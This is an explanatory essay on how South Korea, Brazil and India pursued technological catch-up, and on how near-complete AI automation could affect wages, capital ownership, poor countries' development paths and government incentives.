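South Korea relied on its *chaebol*, large family-controlled business groups such as Samsung. The government gave them cheap credit, exclusive licences and protection from imports, according to K-Developedia, a Korean website about the country's development. In return, the government expected results, above all exports. Kim (1997) calls this "reciprocal subsidy" in *The Evolution of Governance and the Growth Dynamics*.

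Samsung bought a small chipmaker in 1974, but in the late 1970s Korean factories still mostly did simple assembly for foreign companies. In 1983, Samsung decided to specialise in DRAM, the memory that holds whatever a computer is working on. It licensed a design from the American company Micron and produced its first samples that December, about four years behind the leaders, according to *FAB*, an online history of the chip industry. Its next chip passed IBM's quality tests.

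Memory prices collapsed in 1985, and Samsung survived years of losses on chips partly because its other businesses were profitable. It was then lucky that a July 1986 agreement between Japan and the United States required Japanese chipmakers to stop selling below market prices, which made room for newcomers, according to Daum's *Complacency is the biggest enemy*. Meanwhile, the Korean state organised a joint research project to develop a chip that could store 4 million bits. With this chip, Korean companies caught up with their foreign rivals, according to the state electronics institute (ETRI, 2015).

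Samsung's share of the world memory market was close to zero in 1984, 5.6% in 1988 and 10.2% in 1993, when it became the largest producer. South Korea overtook Japan in 1999, according to Shin (2015). Many of the industry's senior engineers had studied under one professor, Kim Choong-Ki, at a university the government founded in 1971 to train scientists and engineers.

The chaebol used cheap credit to borrow so heavily that several collapsed in the financial crisis of 1997, and the government needed an emergency loan from the IMF. Two of the three big memory makers, Hyundai and LG, merged their chip businesses in 1999 under government pressure, and creditors had to rescue the combined company, which is now SK Hynix.

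South Korea's success was also narrow. In 1993, memory made up 85% of its chip production but only 19% of the chips it used, according to Kim. It imported most of the other chips it used. A country can evidently catch up without being self-sufficient.

### Brazil's protected computers

To gain technological independence, Brazil's military government reserved the small-computer market for Brazilian companies from 1977, though foreign companies such as IBM could still make large machines there. The local companies mostly copied IBM and Apple designs.

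Luzio and Greenstein (1993), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, compared the prices of 513 Brazilian computer models with American prices for similar machines. Brazilian computers improved quickly, but they cost 70–100% more and stayed three to five years behind. One reason was that manufacturers had to buy local parts, some of which cost two to five times the world price.

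Buyers lost savings equal to nearly 20% of what Brazil spent on these computers, according to the published version of the study by Luzio and Greenstein (1995). The estimate in the 1993 draft was 33%. Legal sales averaged about $436 million a year between 1984 and 1988, so 20% would be about $87 million a year, compared with Taiwan's budget of $10 million for four years. Part of Brazil's $87 million went to local manufacturers as extra income, so the country did not lose all of it. But the estimate leaves out the harm to other industries, such as carmakers that needed computer-controlled tools.

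Ordinary customers often bought from smugglers, who by one estimate supplied 65% of the market by 1991. Ministries and large companies couldn't, because inspectors could easily catch them, so their purchases kept the local manufacturers in business.

President Fernando Collor began removing the protection in 1990. Quality-adjusted prices, which had been falling by 4.6% a quarter, then fell by 15% a quarter. Some companies failed. Others formed joint ventures with foreign companies, and their engineers ended up selling the foreign partners' products.

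Beck, in *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990*, credits the policy with building local technical ability and limiting the power of foreign companies for more than a decade. Brazilian banks also became advanced users of automation, partly with local equipment, but the computer industry never became a successful exporter.

### India after IBM

India also began by limiting foreign ownership. A 1973 law restricted foreign companies in most industries to a 40% stake in their Indian businesses. IBM refused to give up control and left in 1978. It had been leasing its Indian customers old machines that it no longer offered in richer countries, so they lost less access to new technology when it left than one might expect.

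A state company called CMC took over maintenance of IBM's machines, and domestic firms such as HCL and Wipro began making computers. Their computers were expensive, and high import duties kept better ones out. But Indian engineers learned to work with equipment from many manufacturers, which later helped them sell their services abroad.

Exports grew quickly only after India opened up again. From 1984, the government cut import duties on computers and made it easier for software exporters to buy foreign machines. Texas Instruments opened a design centre in Bangalore in 1985, and in the 1990s government technology parks offered exporters satellite links. India also had many engineers who spoke English and earned a fraction of American wages. Its software exports grew from a little over $100 million in 1990 to about $6 billion in 2000. IBM returned in 1992, and by 2017 it employed more people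 in India than in the United States.

IBM's departure therefore seems an unlikely cause of the software boom. India's protected hardware companies never became large exporters, and the country still imports most of its chips. Public spending on engineering colleges probably mattered more.

### What separated success from failure

South Korea and Brazil both protected their companies, so protection alone does not explain their different results. Korean chipmakers exported 90% of their output in 1994 and had to match Japanese quality and prices, while a Brazilian manufacturer could keep selling overpriced computers to a ministry that had no legal alternative.

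Taiwan and South Korea also bought foreign designs and training, and both concentrated on one part of the industry. India did the same in software once it allowed exporters to import their tools. All three countries had trained many engineers before they had much work for them.

They also needed foreign buyers, and the United States let its Asian allies sell to it freely for most of this period. A poor country today can't count on the same access. The other conditions were partly under these governments' control, but two successes in chips are a small sample. Taiwan's failure in biotechnology also shows that a government with good institutions can still back the wrong industry.

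### Whether the same route is still open

Catching up with borrowed technology has become easier in some ways. Taiwan paid $3.5 million for a process that was years out of date, while anyone can now download an AI model that is a few months behind the best. AI can also help train engineers. However, people learn much of a trade in their first job, and the World Bank warns that AI could reduce these chances to learn, for example in software services.

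The bigger problem is that cheap labour paid for much of the earlier catch-up. Taiwan and South Korea earned the foreign currency to buy machinery by selling clothes, shoes and radios before they sold chips. India sold the work of low-paid programmers.

Suppose an American bank needs 1,000 hours of programming, which costs $100 an hour at home and $30 in Bangalore. Managing a distant team adds a fixed $10,000. The bank would pay $100,000 at home or $40,000 in India, so it chooses India. If AI cuts the work to 100 hours, the bank would pay $10,000 at home or $13,000 in India. Lower Indian wages now save only $7,000, which doesn't cover the cost of managing the distant team.

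If the cost of managing the team also falls by 90%, India is still 60% cheaper. But each job now brings in $3,000 in wages instead of $30,000, so India needs ten times as many jobs to earn the same amount. Its established companies have customers and experience that may help them find more work, while a new Kenyan company has neither.

A country could still gain from using the technology, as Kenya did with M-Pesa. But these gains bring in little foreign currency, so they wouldn't pay for imported chips and machines the way exports of shoes and radios once did.

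The factory route is more viable for now, because AI is much worse at sewing a shirt than at writing a program. A country could begin with clothing, as South Korea did in the 1960s, and put the earnings into schools and machinery. South Korea took about 30 years to go from clothing to the top of the memory chip industry. A country that starts today would need its garment workers to remain cheaper than robots until it could move into more advanced industries.

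## If AI could do almost all work

Lee's first premise would be strongest if AI could do almost everything that employers now pay people to do. Workers who lost their jobs might then be unable to find others, and poor countries might no longer attract factories with cheap labour. Some forecasters think AI could reach this point in office work before 2028, though physical work may take longer.

### How soon it might happen

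In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. They also expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029.

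Their biggest reason for the change was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

This is thin evidence for such a large change. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the speed-up could be from 1.1 to 2.9, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but removed its evidence for this from the public report. The forecasters have also overestimated progress before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later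 raised the figure to 75%. A deliberate slowdown is also possible, since Anthropic has delayed training its next model over safety concerns, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

Other forecasters reached similar dates without relying on METR's report. For more than a decade, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has given roughly even odds of human-level AI by 2028. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects it slightly later.

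The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even very capable AI would take decades to transform the economy. Companies have to build products around a new model, test them and reorganise their work, and they move slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, for example, missed two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it in a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that many people will eventually supervise AI.

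New companies needn't be that slow, though existing ones may well be. A start-up that uses AI for all of its bookkeeping has no old department to reorganise, and it can take customers from firms that have one. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect this kind of competition to force companies to automate. They predicted that firms would first stop hiring beginners and only later dismiss experienced staff. The weak hiring of young people in several rich countries so far fits this prediction, but it doesn't show that the dismissals will follow.

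### What people could still earn

Suppose the compute to do a year's office work costs $500. No employer in Boston or Manila would then pay a person more than $500 for the same work. An American bookkeeper who earned $50,000 would lose at least 99% of that, and a Filipino bookkeeper who earned $5,000 would lose at least 90%. Both could still find work by charging $400 a year, but that wouldn't be enough to live on in either country.

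The limit depends on the price of compute, which could be high if companies have better uses for it. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo develops this idea in a model of an economy where AI can do all valuable work if it has enough compute, and where the supply of compute keeps growing. The model separates *bottleneck* work, such as producing energy, from *supplementary* work, such as live performance. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, so companies eventually automate all of it. They may leave some supplementary work to people, but only if people do it for less than the compute would cost.

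In the model, human work ends up as a fixed addition to a growing stock of compute. Suppose all the people in an economy can do as much work as 100 units of compute, and each unit produces $1 billion a year.

| Units of compute | Total output | Wages | Wages as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 billion | $100 billion | 50% |
| 900 | $1,000 billion | $100 billion | 10% |
| 9,900 | $10,000 billion | $100 billion | 1% |

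Workers earn the same amount in every row, while the owners of compute receive all of the growth. Many other models give a similar result. In every standard model of automation and growth, labour's share of income falls towards zero if automation goes far enough, according to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*

Restrepo also concludes, more optimistically, that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If they weren't, a cross-section of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. This argument requires that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed farmland that a data-centre company wanted, its workers might not be able to afford the rent.

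The argument also does little to show that a single country would be protected. A zone without AI would need every kind of worker, and the Philippines doesn't make all of its own fuel, medicine and machinery. It pays for the rest with exports to countries that would be using AI.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe a race between automation and the building of new capital, such as machines. They rank tasks by complexity and assume AI learns the simpler ones first. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and enough very complex ones remain, wages could rise forever. If there is a limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if companies automate so quickly that too many people compete for the remaining tasks. Drago and Laine point to another of the paper's scenarios, in which automation advances quickly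 and then stalls, and wages fall sharply but later recover.

The oldest of these models, from the economist Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), gives the fastest growth. Hanson found that wages could rise while computers did only some jobs and then fall as fast as the price of computers. The Council of Economic Advisers cites his paper for growth of 45% a year once AI can do all human tasks, which would make an economy about 41 times as large after ten years. The Council also cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add only about 1% to American output over ten years. The estimates differ so much mainly because Acemoglu assumes that people will still do most tasks. Hanson's result also requires computers to become cheap enough to replace people in nearly every job.

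### Why income would follow ownership

Trammell and Patel explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* why owning capital would matter more than it does now. A carpenter with one hammer benefits little from a second. When owners build more tools than workers can use, each tool earns less and each worker becomes more valuable. This has helped keep capital's share of income in developed countries between 20% and 40%. If robots could use the tools, labor would no longer be scarce, and extra capital could keep earning high returns. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital.

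This result requires capital to replace labour so well that a shortage of workers no longer limits production. *Dos Capital*, by thezvi, lists other assumptions behind the forecast of extreme inequality, including a world stable enough for families to pass on their wealth and higher investment returns for people who are already rich. A war, a revolution or a heavy tax on capital could lead to a very different distribution of wealth.

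Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, gives two reasons why capital's share of income might not reach 100%. If production needs something that people can't make more of, such as land, each new robot will eventually add less output than the last. Fast progress also makes AI equipment obsolete, so owners must spend much of what they earn on replacing it. These are good reasons, but neither would bring wages back. If land became the scarce resource, the money would go to landowners rather than workers.

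### Countries with many workers and little capital

The table shows what could happen to a rich and a poor country if competition from AI cut wages to $500 a year per person in both. It assumes that income from capital quadruples everywhere and that prices stay the same.

| Income per person | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Wages today | $40,000 | $5,000 |
| Capital income today | $20,000 | $1,000 |
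| **Total today** | **$60,000** | **$6,000** |
| Wages after automation | $500 | $500 |
| Capital income after automation | $80,000 | $4,000 |
| **Total after automation** | **$80,500** | **$4,500** |

The rich country gains a third and the poor country loses a quarter, so the rich country goes from 10 times as rich as the poor one to about 18 times. If capital income then keeps growing at the same rate in both, the ratio levels off at 20, the ratio of their capital incomes. Trammell and Patel also conclude that countries' relative incomes would stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with.

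The poor country's average income would return to its old level once capital income had risen 5.5-fold. At Hanson's growth rate of 45% a year, that would happen less than a year after capital income had quadrupled. However, a market trader who owns no capital would still have only $500.

A poor country could also no longer use cheap labour to become rich, as South Korea did. A factory without workers would save nothing on wages by moving from a country where they are $20 an hour to one where they are $2.

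Companies might still build automated factories in a country for its cheap land or electricity, since they wouldn't need skilled workers nearby. But these factories would pay no wages, and their owners could threaten to build the next one elsewhere if the government raised taxes. Trammell and Patel illustrate this with an investor who has equal amounts of capital in two countries and responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. The second country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade if capital earns 5% a year, or after one year if it earns 100%. Fast growth would therefore make capital harder to tax just when governments most needed the money.

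### Comparative advantage

Many economists would reply that people will always have something to sell. In 1817, David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. The better country gains by concentrating on what it does best and buying the rest. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss this argument for a case in which AI is to people as people are to ants. AI might still trade with us, because it can't spend the same time on two tasks.

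Comparative advantage supports high wages only while compute is scarce. Suppose an hour of compute can produce either a drug design worth $1,000 or a sales report. If no more compute is available, using the hour on the report means giving up the drug design, so a company would pay a person $300 to write the report instead. But if the company can rent another hour of compute for $2, it can have both, and it would pay a person at most $2 for the report.

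Restrepo explains why people could not keep some essential tasks to themselves. If AI and people each did half of the bottleneck work, the AI half would keep expanding while the human half stayed the same size. Human work would hold back the whole economy, and companies would have a strong reason to automate it too. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory, which doesn't require both countries to specialise. In Restrepo's model, AI is like a very large country, which may make both products. Its costs then set the price that the small country can charge.

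Ricardo's theory doesn't guarantee that the income from trade is enough to live on. Horses were still useful for some farm work after tractors arrived, but that work no longer paid for their feed. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to 3 million in 1960. People can vote and own property, which gives them other ways to get an income, but those don't come from comparative advantage.

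Drago and Laine cite a guess by the researcher Matthew Barnett that wages have about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence level before 2045, and a two-in-three chance before 2125. The first figure isn't higher partly because Barnett expects some human work to remain useful alongside AI for a while.

### Very cheap goods

A low wage would matter less if AI also made everything cheap. If prices fell by 99%, $500 would buy what $50,000 does now. The prices of food, housing and fuel matter most to poor people.

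Suppose a family earns $5,000 a year and spends half of it on food, housing and fuel and half on things that AI then makes 99% cheaper, such as lessons, entertainment and medical advice. The same purchases would now cost $2,500 for the essentials and $25 for the rest. If the family's income fell to $500, it could afford only about a fifth of them. But if robots also made the essentials 90% cheaper, the total would be $275, and the family would be better off than before.

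Prices would probably fall furthest for goods that need little land or energy. A country where people own their homes and farms would be safer than one where most people rent, because owners don't have to outbid a data centre for the land they live on. Subsistence farmers are often among the poorest people today, but those with secure rights to their land could be less at risk than clerks in rented flats.

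### Minerals, energy and land

Countries with natural resources would still have an income that doesn't depend on wages. Trammell and Patel point out that American companies are building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil, not its workers. But they estimate that only about 5% of world income goes to the owners of natural resources. Even if the poorest countries owned all of these resources, it would probably be a long time before they received more than 5% of world income.

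Five per cent of a much larger economy could still be a lot of money. Five per cent of today's world output is about $5.8 trillion a year, or $1,450 each for four billion people. If output grew tenfold, it would be $14,500 each. But resources are spread very unevenly, and foreigners own many of them, including about half of those in South Africa. Bangladesh has 170 million people and few minerals, so it would gain far less than Qatar.

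### Slow progress in robotics

Drago and Laine wrote in April 2025 that capable robots seemed further away than AI that could do office work. If that is still true, manual workers have more time than clerks before machines can do their jobs, and poor countries have many more manual workers. For a while, a builder in Dhaka might earn more, as AI made design and planning cheaper and more people could afford to build. But displaced office workers would look for manual jobs, which would hold wages down.

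Low pay also protects workers from robots, but only as long as it stays low. Suppose a robot costs $20,000, lasts five years, and needs $1,000 a year in electricity and repairs, for a total of $5,000 a year. If it runs day and night and does the work of three people, it costs about $1,670 a year for each person it replaces. An American factory worker earning $40,000 would lose the job. A Bangladeshi garment worker earning $1,500 would keep it, but a raise of more than about $170 would make the worker more expensive than the robot. Bangladesh would keep its factories, but its factory wages couldn't rise many times over, as South Korea's did.

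This protection could also end suddenly. If AI replaces human researchers in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, it could speed up the design of robots as well as software. Building millions of robots would still take mines, factories and electricity.

### Owning foreign shares

A country could prepare by buying part of the capital that might replace its workers. To replace wages of $5,000 a year per person with an investment that pays 5% a year, it would need $100,000 per person, which is about 25 years of output for the Philippines. If returns rose to 20%, $25,000 would be enough, but the country would have to buy before other investors expected those returns and pushed up the price.

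Ordinary savers can't easily buy shares in the most promising companies. Trammell and Patel report that private firms, whose shares aren't traded on a stock exchange, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. A large state or pension fund, unlike most individuals, can often invest in them. The risk of obsolescence that Albrecht describes also applies to a country that invests its savings in AI, because the company that leads this year might be bankrupt in five years.

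### The comparison with oil states

Full automation could change what governments want as well as what workers earn. Most governments today get much of their money by taxing people's work and spending, so they have a reason to build schools and roads, because educated people with good jobs pay more tax. Drago and Laine argue that this reason would disappear if most revenue came from AI. They call the result the "intelligence curse", after the *resource curse*, the tendency of some countries with valuable natural resources to be poorer or less democratic than expected.

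The Democratic Republic of Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Rulers paid by mining companies can neglect almost everyone else. Korinek and Stiglitz similarly argue that workers gained political power as well as higher wages during the Industrial Revolution because so many of them were needed, and they fear that labour-saving technology could do the opposite.

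But oil states differ widely. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat in power for decades. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109 per thousand. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference partly by the threat of revolt, which gave Oman's rulers a reason to share the money.

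Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could watch for opponents and use drones against them. An oil state still needs the loyalty of human soldiers and police officers, while a fully automated state might not.

Norway is the best-known counterexample. Oil provides about 30% of its government's revenue, and its sovereign wealth fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. Norway had a stable democracy, honest officials and a critical press before it found oil, so voters could insist on a share. Drago and Laine accept the example but think few countries could copy it. They cite research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

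Researchers dispute the resource curse itself. Smith and Waldner suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that its political effects may appear only in certain places or periods, such as after the oil-price rise of the 1970s. The United States and Canada grew rich partly from natural resources and remained democracies. Frankel (2026) finds in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse?* that experience in Norway, Chile and Australia doesn't support the idea that rising resource production necessarily crowds out manufacturing. This history gives reason to worry about countries with already weak institutions, but it doesn't show that income from AI would turn every government against its people.

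AI also differs from oil because an oilfield can produce for decades, while a rival can overtake an AI model within months. A government that relied on the profits of one AI company would have a less dependable income than Saudi Arabia does. It might therefore want other sources of revenue, but workers could provide that revenue only if their work still had value.

The argument applies to AI-rich states too. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. If wages collapsed, the United States would have to rely much more on taxing companies, and its workers would lose the power to strike. They could still vote, and Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become easier in a democracy, because high taxes would no longer discourage people from working. China's workers have no such vote. Lee assumed that both governments would use AI profits to support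 their own unemployed, but they might not do so even if they could afford to.

Foreign subsidies could create the same problem in a dependent state, since a government that lives on money from Washington or Beijing depends less on its own taxpayers. The subsidies might not reach the public at all. Suppose an AI-rich state wants access to the data and market of a country with 50 million people. Giving every person $500 a year would cost $25 billion. Paying 100,000 soldiers and officials $10,000 each would cost $1 billion and might be enough to keep a friendly government in power.
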